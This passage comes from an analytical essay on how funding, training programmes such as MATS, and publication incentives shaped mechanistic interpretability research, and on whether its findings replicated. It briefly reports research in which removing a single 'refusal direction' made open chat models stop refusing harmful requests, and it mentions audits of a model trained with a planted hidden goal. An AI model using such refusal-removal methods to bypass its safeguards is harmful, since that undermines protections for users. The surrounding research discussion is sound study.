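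Olah recommended that beginners study new features and circuits because the work carried "comparatively low research risk". A newcomer could reliably find something new, work out how the network computes it and have a fairly interesting result. This is a good description of a Kuhnian puzzle, and it came from a founder of the leading laboratory, writing in a foundation's call for proposals. His argument also depended on the subject being tractable, because he could hardly have promised beginners reliable results if networks had contained nothing they could find. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had not worked on interpretability, replied that he was very excited about the plan, especially about studying small parts of models without worrying too much about scale.

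Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint has some factual support in who wrote the call, but the awards don't suggest that interpretability was favoured. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), published by Good Ventures, the foundation whose grants Open Philanthropy recommended, gives a total of $16,604,737 and names 24 recipients. Six are listed under interpretability, seven under techniques for enhancing human feedback, and eight under truthful and honest AI. Open Philanthropy's earlier list has a lower total and includes four people missing from the later one. Together the lists name 28 people, eight of them for interpretability.

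Neither list divides the money by topic. If all 28 had received equal amounts from the final total, the eight would have had about $4.7 million. Open Philanthropy's call allowed up to $1 million per proposal over up to two years, which would limit eight initial grants to $8 million. Both figures are guesses, but they indicate the scale. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $562,128 for David Bau, whose group made the Eiffel Tower edit, to study large language models for two years.

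The next large call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), showed more scepticism. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Seven of the 21 topics came under "model transparency", so an equal division would have given them about $13 million. That is again a guess, and probably a poor one, because the staff marked eight topics as favourites and only one of those was in the transparency group. That topic was practical applications of "white-box" techniques, which use access to a model's internals.

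Applicants for that topic had to compare their methods with the best black-box ones, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy's detailed guidance (2025) explains why. In one study, steering a model with SAE features had reduced bias no more than careful prompting. In another, a black-box method had estimated the probability of rare outputs better than a method based on activations. The staff also wrote that, as far as they knew, probes had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight. They asked for benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods on the same tasks, much as DARPA had done for speech recognition.

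Applications to Open Philanthropy closed in the month that Amodei published his essay. Open Philanthropy raised its requirements while Anthropic increased its commitment, although both were looking at much the same public evidence. The amount to spend must therefore have depended on who the sponsor was, and not on that evidence alone. Anthropic may have known of unpublished results, or Open Philanthropy may have seen less need to support a topic that companies were already funding.

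The 2025 call also gives direct evidence that grant-makers prefer research they know how to judge. The staff warned that their list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". They set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and they advised applicants who had other options to avoid these topics. A young researcher who wanted a grant therefore had a good reason to do experiments instead. But most of the favoured experiments were not about interpretability. Four of the five topics in adversarial machine learning, including tests of AI control, were favourites. The call helps explain why conceptual alignment research has struggled to grow, but not why interpretability became more popular than control.

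Newer funders do not seem to have concentrated on interpretability either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits and listed three topics: making open models safer, understanding alignment failures, and measuring risk. The list was deliberately incomplete, so an interpretability project could still have applied. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, includes projects on cybersecurity, dangerous uses of AI agents, and groups of interacting models. The British government's AI Security Institute oversees a larger programme, the Alignment Project. *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the programme has more than £27 million and has funded 60 projects in eight countries.

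### Investors and the value of a working tool

Venture capital came last and in much larger amounts. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's first round in August 2024. A $50 million round followed in April 2025. In February 2026, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported a third round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goodfire had raised $207 million in eighteen months. The $150 million round was about nine times the size of Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards for all topics.

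The investors backed researchers whom other institutions had already paid to develop their skills. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* advertises a team from OpenAI and Google DeepMind whose members wrote three of the field's most-cited papers. Venture capital cannot explain the exemplars of 2020 to 2022, because no interpretability company of this kind existed then. It can help explain why more people have joined the field since 2024, and why some of them left laboratories and universities.

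Anthropic took part in Goodfire's second round. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese article from November 2026 that relays reporting by The Information, gives the amount as $1 million and calls it Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up. The investment was 2% of the round, so Goodfire could easily have managed without it. Amodei's endorsement may have helped Goodfire more than the money, because other investors would want to know what the head of a frontier laboratory thought. The announcement quotes him calling interpretability "among the best bets" for making networks understandable.

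The sponsors are less independent of one another than the table suggests, so their agreement should count for less. An Anthropic founder wrote part of one foundation's call for proposals, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire. Eric Schmidt, whose organisation Schmidt Sciences sponsored the review of open problems, invested in Goodfire's third round.

Commercial value would be a rival to the epistemic explanation if companies paid for interpretability whether or not it worked, but if they pay because the tools find real mechanisms, their spending is a sign of real results. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* claims that the company used interpretability to train a language model to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, half as often, and that it found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying what a biological model had learned. Its named partners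 include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. These claims come from a fundraising announcement, and their value as evidence depends on whether other people can confirm them.

Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation is little evidence that its methods already work, because investors may value a company highly for how profitable success would be, even if success is unlikely. Suppose an investor thinks Goodfire has a 10% chance of becoming worth $20 billion and a 90% chance of becoming worth nothing. Its expected value is then $2 billion, so buying shares at a $1.25 billion valuation looks worthwhile despite the 90% chance of losing everything. These probabilities are invented, but venture capital often works this way.

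Goodfire dates its report on Alzheimer's to 28 January 2026, eight days before the funding news, and its report on hallucinations to 11 February, six days after. Investors usually negotiate for weeks or months and may see results before the public does, so these dates cannot show whether the results attracted the money.

OpenAI's interest is more informative because its staff can judge the technology. According to IT之家, OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when it was investigating safety incidents involving its models and wanted to understand their behaviour better. A senior manager suggested buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several AI developers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports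 that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Cammarata co-wrote the Circuits articles, which provided the field's first exemplars, while he was employed there.

The reports describe talks, and nobody has to pay a price that a manager mentions in talks. But in November OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work inside the company and look for unexpected behaviour during training. OpenAI presented the arrangement as part of a programme of independent assessments, which could improve its reputation. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that it looks a lot like contract work, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That makes publicity a less convincing motive, because findings that most outsiders never see would do little to make the company look responsible.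 OpenAI probably expects practical help, which is evidence that well-informed people find the tools promising, though not yet that the tools work.

### How many people, and what share of the money

Estimates of the field's size are rough. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) puts that agenda, which Nanda's team has adopted, at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. That would be 15% to 30% of the couple of hundred people Nanda estimates are in mechanistic interpretability, but the two groups only partly overlap, since some pragmatic work isn't mechanistic, and the upper estimate is twice the lower one. We couldn't tell from such rough head counts whether interpretability is a third larger than another safety agenda, though we might detect a fivefold or tenfold difference.

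Author lists give a rough idea of how laboratories compare with grant recipients. Eight people wrote Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper on Anthropic's search for a planted goal has 35 authors, some from outside the interpretability team, so neither number is the size of a team. Still, few academics could assemble a group as large as the second. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, the largest initial grant in the 2021 call would pay for about three people for two years. Monte MacDiarmid, one of the 35 authors, was among the eight people Open Philanthropy funded for interpretability in 2022, so foundation money may have helped prepare at least one researcher for laboratory work.

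Total spending on AI safety is somewhat better documented. For 2025, the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving, $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $30 million from Macroscopic and $10 million from Schmidt Sciences. Expected giving for 2026 includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. These sums cover all kinds of AI safety work, and the bulletin does not divide them by research topic.

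Interpretability's share would also depend heavily on what counts as safety funding. If interpretability received 5% of the $535 million that those five funders gave in 2025, it would have received about $27 million. Adding Goodfire's $50 million round to both that amount and the total would raise the share to 13% without any change in the research. Including laboratory salaries would change the share again, as would counting only the part of Goodfire's budget that goes to safety.

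## Training programmes, hiring and publication

Some AI safety funding pays for training programmes that turn students and software engineers into researchers within a few months. A newcomer to interpretability might work through a tutorial, try a problem from a published list, join a programme, write a paper and then look for a job. At each step, newcomers learn to work the way their teachers do. This shared training could make the field look cumulative even if many of its findings were wrong.

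### Tutorials, problem lists and software

Nanda wrote a series of posts called "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", partly for people who had never tried the work. In a talk he described as partly an advertisement for the series, he suggested that beginners train a small model on a simple task and work out how the model does it, as he had done with modular addition. He also gave away small models to practise on and a software library, TransformerLens, for studying them. ARENA, a course for people who want to become alignment engineers, uses the same library in exercises on induction heads.

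Skill with these tools has become a measure of competence. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS, the programme through which Nanda trains newcomers, asked participants to rate their technical skills out of ten. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the programme asked those doing theory to consider how strong their mathematics was, and those doing mechanistic interpretability to consider how well they could use "TransformerLens and other tools".

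Former trainees produce some of the material that later trainees use. MATS reports that a member of its summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Apollo organised the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, and Sharkey has been a MATS mentor. If the respondent is right, MATS indirectly helped to produce a list of problems from which its trainees can now choose projects.

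### A project with a mentor

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered 12 weeks of research with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Neel Nanda runs his own selection process alongside the main one. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* set out a plan to teach about 32 people online and take about eight of them on to a 12-week project. In the winter of 2023–24, his trainees spent a month practising techniques on a remote course, which ended with a short period of research that helped decide who could stay. The other MATS participants instead discussed AI safety strategy, including which problems mattered. It would therefore not be surprising if interpretability researchers came to agree about techniques sooner than about the significance of their results.

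The Anthropic Fellows Program also gives newcomers a research project, and one of these projects shows how trainees extend their hosts' methods. An ordinary SAE produces features for each token separately, so even a short conversation can yield thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax. In this project, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the researchers averaged a model's activations over each whole message and trained an SAE on the averages. A Claude model judging the results preferred the new features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick out one message from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the old.

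The researchers took a known tool, found a practical fault in it and measured whether their change helped, as one would hope in a cumulative science. But both tests compare one kind of SAE with another, and neither shows that the features play a causal role in the model's computation. A long series of similar improvements could leave that question open.

### How much of the training is in interpretability

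MATS has published more about its trainees than most programmes. The table draws on its retrospectives, on *MATS mentor selection*, and on MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The shares are only roughly comparable because they count different things.

| Cohort | Applications | Places | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | A fifth of projects (mechanistic work only) |
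| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 44% of research (37% of talks featured mechanistic work) |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | no figure | 35% of research (planned) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | Deliberately reduced (no figure) |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 8 of 34 empirical research streams, not counting Nanda's |

Interpretability has not always been the largest topic at MATS. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Gil, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reported that a third of projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. Interpretability took the lead that winter, when 18% of research was on evaluations and 17% on oversight and control. The organisers thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and decided to reduce its share. In the discussion of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a staff member said they planned to have 27% of the next cohort's research on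 oversight and control. MATS says it continued this shift in winter 2024–25. By summer 2026 it had 13 empirical streams (each a mentor or group of mentors with their trainees) on oversight and control and 11 on dangerous capabilities.

The organisers made this change while interpretability was still the most popular topic among both applicants and potential mentors. MATS had about 60 places in a field of about 500 technical researchers, and the organisers wrote that they might unintentionally steer the whole field by supporting too many mentors with one style of research. They have little reason to exaggerate this danger, so their concern is fairly good evidence that training programmes can affect what a field studies.

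Funders had some influence too. A commenter on the summer 2023 retrospective complained that the programme favoured projects with quick feedback and legible results over speculative ones. A staff member replied that research which often "touches reality" tends to have the highest expected value, but that funders' preferences also partly determined the choice of mentors. The programme had few mentors to choose from, and turned down only about two volunteers. By the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors were asking for 223 trainees in total, so the organisers had much more say in what newcomers would study.

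Interpretability's smaller share of participants may not have meant fewer people. In the winter of 2023–24, a 44% share of 63 participants would be about 28 people. In summer 2026, the interpretability streams other than Nanda's listed 41 applicants they wanted. If two thirds of those received offers, as in the whole programme, and Nanda took his usual eight, the total would be about 35. These rough estimates suggest that the number of people in interpretability stayed about the same while other topics grew faster.

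### Who gets in

MATS (2026) analysed its own admissions in unusual detail. In summer 2026, 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the final stage, where they applied to individual streams. According to *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the streams ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. According to *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, interpretability streams ranked 6.8% of the people who applied to them, compared with 8.6% for dangerous capabilities and 9.4% for oversight and control. The gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

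Most applicants seem not to have been committed to one topic. Of the 804 people at the final stage, 604 applied to at least one interpretability stream and 627 to at least one on oversight and control. At least 427 therefore applied to both, although one stream that belongs to both groups accounts for some of the overlap. Whether many newcomers become interpretability researchers may therefore depend on which mentors the programme chooses and which trainees those mentors choose.

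Interpretability mentors at MATS favoured applicants with strong mathematics. MATS scored applicants on research, machine-learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills, and estimated how each score affected the odds of being ranked. With the other scores held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in the mathematics score multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for interpretability (e^1.16) and by only 1.2 for oversight and control (e^0.15). (The accompanying text says that control mentors weighted mathematics strongly negatively, which contradicts the table.) Control mentors gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. These figures suggest that the taste for elegant mathematics that Nanda described in the field comes at least partly from how mentors select people, rather than from how they train them.

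### Jobs and legible careers

If interpretability applicants are easier to judge than others, a standard set of scores should predict interpretability mentors' choices better than other mentors' choices. MATS tested five scores using the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random successful applicant above a random unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.84 for interpretability, 0.75 for oversight and control, and 0.67 for dangerous capabilities. This gives some support to the career-legibility explanation. But the interpretability model had at most 41 successes for estimating the effects of five scores, so its accuracy may be partly luck. The scores also describe applicants' backgrounds, and a person with a legible background can still produce work that is hard to judge.

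There is less evidence about what employers want. The preferences of MATS mentors offer partial evidence, because many mentors work at laboratories and safety organisations that hire. A member of MATS's staff has said that mentors increasingly care most about research ability, generally in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. That would favour interpretability over conceptual research, but it would also favour control and evaluations.

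Personal knowledge of candidates also counts. References from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind that applicants supplied. Nanda persuaded Josh Engels, his former trainee, to leave a PhD early and join his team at Google DeepMind, and told Wiblin that he was "already convinced" Engels was excellent. An employer who has worked with someone does not need their work to be easy for outsiders to judge.

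When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said the programme had helped by improving their skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three together came up more than twice as often. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. Its employment figures are also hard to believe, because they show all 18 respondents from one recent cohort working at frontier laboratories.

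No published data show whether interpretability trainees move into general machine-learning jobs more often than other trainees, as the commenter on career capital would expect. By September 2025, seven of the 50 junior researchers Nanda had mentored worked at major AI companies, but his figure doesn't separate safety jobs from others, and no matching figure exists for a mentor in control or evaluations. Few MATS alumni, across all research topics, report working on AI capabilities. A MATS staff member put the share at 3.7% in 2024, and *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found 1.4%, or one of 72 people. These numbers would be small even if everyone counted had come from interpretability. However, people who left safety may be less likely to answer a safety programme's survey. MATS knows which stream each trainee joined, so it could answer the question by publishing alumni's current jobs by stream.

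Many trainees would like to work at a frontier laboratory. Before a careers fair in the winter of 2023–24, participants showed most interest in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, thought this reasonable because 44% of the participants worked on interpretability and those companies had some of the best teams. In reply to a similar argument, a commenter who works on AI policy said that people may also choose research topics because they want to work at the laboratories. According to figures given in the replies, mentors had rated how strongly each trainee was motivated by reducing the risks from AI. Of those rated 5 out of 10 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier laboratory, compared with 27% of the rest. However, the low-rated group probably contained only about eight people, and laboratory mentors may have rated more strictly.

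### Publishing and prestige

Academic prestige is unlikely to have attracted the first researchers, since a student who wanted it could have chosen many easier routes in machine learning at that time. Asked why academics were doing so little mechanistic interpretability, Nanda said that it did not suit a discipline organised around benchmarks, that its results were often qualitative, and that without agreed ways of making progress it was harder to judge and therefore harder to publish. He thought a good supervisor should probably discourage a student from a topic that would be hard to publish. He was not sure of this explanation and said he might be undervaluing academic work.

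The early researchers published much of their work on websites, including the Circuits articles and Anthropic's early work on transformers. Nanda once challenged himself to write a blog post every day for a month, and Wiblin credits those posts with helping to start the field. The posts may also have won Nanda admirers among people worried about AI risk. The publication record is therefore evidence against academic prestige as the original cause, but not against prestige within that smaller community.

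Conferences became more important as the field grew. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that trainees' approach to their projects was affected by deadlines for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and for a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, another such conference. About 75% of those trainees published their work in some form. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* came out in a machine-learning journal in September 2025. By early 2026, MATS participants on all topics had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations in total. Newcomers to the field can now reasonably hope for academic recognition, which may help keep the field growing, though it cannot explain how the field started.

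The need to publish may also affect how people do research. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of participants considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety, the most common obstacle. That share had fallen during the programme, whereas in the previous cohort it had risen. The organisers thought this was because participants had concentrated on one publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction. Some mentors in the previous cohort had encouraged trainees to change direction often to develop their judgement. A beginner who follows that advice may learn more about which projects are worth doing but finish with nothing to show an employer.

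Some researchers don't have to follow academic customs. Anthropic's interpretability team still posts early results online, including minor points it doesn't expect to turn into papers, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Researchers can build on these results quickly, but without the checks that peer review might provide.

There appears to be no bibliometric study of who cites whom in interpretability. A useful one would record who had mentored each author and compare how often researchers cite people they trained with or worked with and how often they cite strangers working on the same problem. Heavy citation within a mentor's circle would suggest that training connects the papers in the field. It might also mean that few other people study the problem, so the study would need to separate citations that only mention a result from those that test it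 or depend on it.

### Selection, training and incentives

Interpretability researchers could resemble one another for three reasons. Mentors may choose similar people (selection), mentors may teach them the same methods (training), or researchers who use accepted methods may get the papers and jobs that let them stay in the field (incentives). Selection and training could both explain a common style even if no one chose methods to get papers or jobs.

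Selection clearly matters, but applications capture only part of what mentors value. In three MATS cohorts, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of trainees. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them afterwards, perhaps partly because most people with low scores never got in. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that applicants with stronger publication records also published more after the programme. Some of the papers that programmes list as achievements might therefore have been published without the programmes.

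The effects of selection and training are hard to separate among Nanda's trainees. Five of the eight people in his summer 2025 group had little experience of mechanistic interpretability, and he thought they were doing extremely well. Able people can evidently learn the methods fast, but Nanda had chosen these trainees for their promise. In summer 2026, 14 people who had been through his training failed MATS's central filter. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams still ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's own process, compared with 11% of 118 others who had advanced despite low scores. His course may have made them better researchers. He may also have seen talent that the filter missed, or preferred people who had learned to work in his way.

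It is also unclear how many researchers the programmes add. When MATS asked participants what they would otherwise have done in the winter of 2023–24, 37% said alignment research, with or without a mentor, and 21% said a non-alignment job at a technology company. The programme probably affected how the first group did research more than whether they did it.

MATS could estimate the effect of a place by comparing people who received offers with people on the waiting list. Those just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so later differences between them would mostly reflect the training, contacts and reputation that came with a place. But if about half of each group stayed in a field, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points between 126 people with offers and 63 on the waiting list. For interpretability alone, with perhaps 27 offers and 14 people waiting,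 the gap could be 32 points. MATS would have to combine several cohorts to detect anything but a very large effect.

MATS could get clearer results by assigning people at random when an interpretability stream and a control stream both want them and they are happy with either. The two groups would then have the same average ability and tastes, so any difference in what they studied two years later would come from where they trained. To measure the effect of incentives, researchers could compare trainees of the same mentor whose first papers were narrowly accepted or rejected by a conference. If those with accepted papers were much more likely to keep using the same methods, rewards would be shaping the field in a way that neither selection nor training could explain.

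## Do interpretability findings hold up and build on one another?

Mentors can teach a method to hundreds of newcomers whether or not its results are true. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) helped introduce sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the field. Hoagy Cunningham was a MATS trainee, and MATS lists 1,062 citations for the paper. The citations show that the method spread, but not that it works. Better evidence is whether other people could repeat well-known findings and whether the later work they built on them held up.

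### Findings that lasted

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova of the University of Amsterdam tested the broadest claim about induction heads, that they account for much of large models' ability to learn from their prompts. In two openly available models, they switched off the small share of attention heads that behaved most like induction heads. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, which left the models close to guessing.

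In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) at Berkeley compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. Some heads do both jobs, so removing one kind can damage the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also removed each kind while sparing heads that scored highly on the other. In the 12 models they tested, learning from examples depended mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads, especially in the larger models. But many of these function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training.

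The mechanism has therefore held up, but the claim about its importance has become weaker. Neither team worked for Anthropic, which published the original paper, and both used models that anyone can download. The epistemic explanation predicts this pattern. It also predicts that checking old findings will lead to new ones, as it did when Yin and Steinhardt learned something new about how another mechanism develops.

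Activation patching has lasted too, although researchers now use it more carefully. They can make the second input by adding random noise to a name or by swapping it for a different name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the two methods could point to different parts of the same network. They recommended swapping, because noise can put a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

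The idea that networks represent features as directions at first seemed to fail an early test, but later passed it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which look for a direction, were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while more flexible probes were wrong on less than 2%. About five months later, Nanda found that the model tracks which pieces belong to the player about to move, rather than which are black or white, and that a linear probe for this works almost perfectly. He published the result with Lee and Wattenberg in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

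Researchers can also use directions to control models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models. When they removed one direction from a model's activations, it mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added the direction, it refused harmless ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found that several directions can control refusal, some independently of one another. The 2024 paper's claim of a single direction was therefore too strong, but its intervention works.

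*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a probe or an edit can show that a network represents something as a direction without showing superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Successful probes and edits are sometimes taken as support for both.

### Where facts are, and how good a circuit is

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and also claimed to show where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a sentence until the model could no longer give the right answer. They then restored the original activations one place at a time, and found that restoring MLP layers in the middle of the network did most to bring the answer back. They chose to edit those layers, using a method called ROME.

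In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly the restoration test indicated that a layer stored a fact with how well editing the fact in that layer worked. Across facts and layers, they found almost no relation. Edits often succeeded in layers where the test had found little sign of the fact, even though it seems obvious that one should edit a fact where it is stored. In one variant of the task, the test results helped a little in predicting success, but knowing which layer had been edited helped far more.

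ROME still changes a model's answers, but the inference from restoring activations to editing the model failed. Restoring a layer's activations shows that they are enough to revive an answer under those conditions, not that the layer is the only or best place to change it. Hase and colleagues were able to publish eleven months after the original paper because the model, the method and the facts were all available. This case also fits the epistemic explanation.

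Researchers have found it harder to agree on how to evaluate a circuit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this prediction to a circuit of 26 attention heads. When they replaced all activity outside the circuit with averages, the remaining heads kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

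Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that seemingly minor choices in the test change scores like this a great deal. A researcher can remove whole heads or only the links between them, and can replace their activity with an average or with activity from another prompt. The 87% therefore depends partly on the procedure as well as on GPT-2. Chughtai was also first author of the 2023 explanation of a small network that two later groups revised.

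Yet the circuit itself has been useful in later work. At Brown University, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found it again in a larger version of GPT-2. They also found that the model used about 78% of the same heads for a different task, naming the colour of an object in a list, which it got right only 49.6% of the time. They used their knowledge of the first circuit to identify four misbehaving heads, adjusted them, and raised accuracy to 93.7%. Explaining one behaviour had shown them how to repair another, which is real accumulation. By contrast, for almost two years researchers compared circuits using an unreliable score whose meaning they had not settled. The ease of experiments explains the repair and the lack of agreed standards explains the unreliable scores, with little need to invoke money or prestige.

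### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a harder case because so many people worked on them. In July 2024, Chris Olah wrote on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in the field, and that researchers had since made "very significant progress" on it. His optimism had a basis in work at Anthropic, where researchers had trained an SAE on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and had a person rate how understandable the SAE's features and the model's neurons were, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0.

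Others made stronger claims. Goodfire, while building tools for the model Llama 3, called SAEs the most successful method of their kind so far. Sequoia Capital wrote on its podcast page *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that Goodfire's team had "successfully disentangled" superposition.

A high rating shows that a person can make sense of a feature, but not that the feature is useful, that another SAE would find it, or that the network learned it. Researchers tested all three between January and March 2025, and SAEs did badly each time.

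In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs are useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes for this task, then tried them on kinds of request missing from the training data, such as attempts to trick the model. A plain linear probe on the activations was almost perfect even on these. A probe using about 20 SAE features learned the training examples but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests.

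Part of the reason is simple algebra. An SAE splits an activation x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error e, so a linear probe with weights w computes

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e.

A probe trained only on the SAE's features cannot use the second term, the reconstruction error. The team found that probes trained on the reconstruction x̂ also did worse on unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the original activation x, so the SAE had evidently discarded useful information.

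Stanford researchers reached a similar verdict on control as well as detection with their benchmark, AxBench. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists the benchmark's subtitle as "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Asking a model to talk about something was the most effective way to make it do so.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether SAEs learn the same features each time they are trained. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. About 30% of the features matched, so a second run would find roughly 92,000 features that the first had not. Both sets might describe the model usefully, but neither can be the list of units that the network itself uses.

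The most awkward result comes from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated ratings of how interpretable the features were came out about the same as for trained networks. A random network still produces similar activations whenever it reads the same word, so an SAE can find a "Michael" feature that comes entirely from the text. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even when a network has no superposition, so finding such features is not evidence of superposition.

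*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers found that features they had thought were precise were much vaguer. For instance, a feature for "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

These results came about a year and a half after the first SAE papers on language models. Google DeepMind's team published its own negative results only eight months after giving away hundreds of SAEs. A team concerned mainly with its reputation could have kept quiet, so the refutation fits the epistemic explanation well.

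The nature of the subject does less to explain the size of the earlier enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A forum post entitled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* put SAEs at half of mechanistic interpretability, and argued that so many talented people were unlikely to be mistaken. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had chosen the method independently, because many had learned from the same tutorials and used the same free SAEs. For more than a year, researchers also usually judged success by whether people found the features easy to interpret. Shared tools and teaching explain how so many people came to rely on one method before anyone had compared it thoroughly with simple alternatives.

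Researchers have since built benchmarks to make such comparisons routine. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, scored SAEs on eight measures and found that SAEs that improved on the usual technical measures were not reliably more useful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested how well methods find circuits and locate where a model represents a particular variable. On the second task, SAE features did no better than neurons. Neither benchmark has the authority that DARPA's speech contests had, but both make it harder to publish a method based only on attractive examples.

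Researchers still train SAEs. Neuronpedia hosts sets for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, including some from the Chinese company Alibaba. This may be habit, but an SAE can help someone explore a model without knowing what to look for, which a probe cannot do. The teams that searched Anthropic's model for a hidden goal used SAEs this way. In May 2026, Neuronpedia announced a collaboration with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but a fluent description can still be wrong. Researchers will need to test the new tool with the controls they were late to apply to SAEs, especially a comparison with simple probes and a trial on untrained networks.

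### Are neurons already readable?

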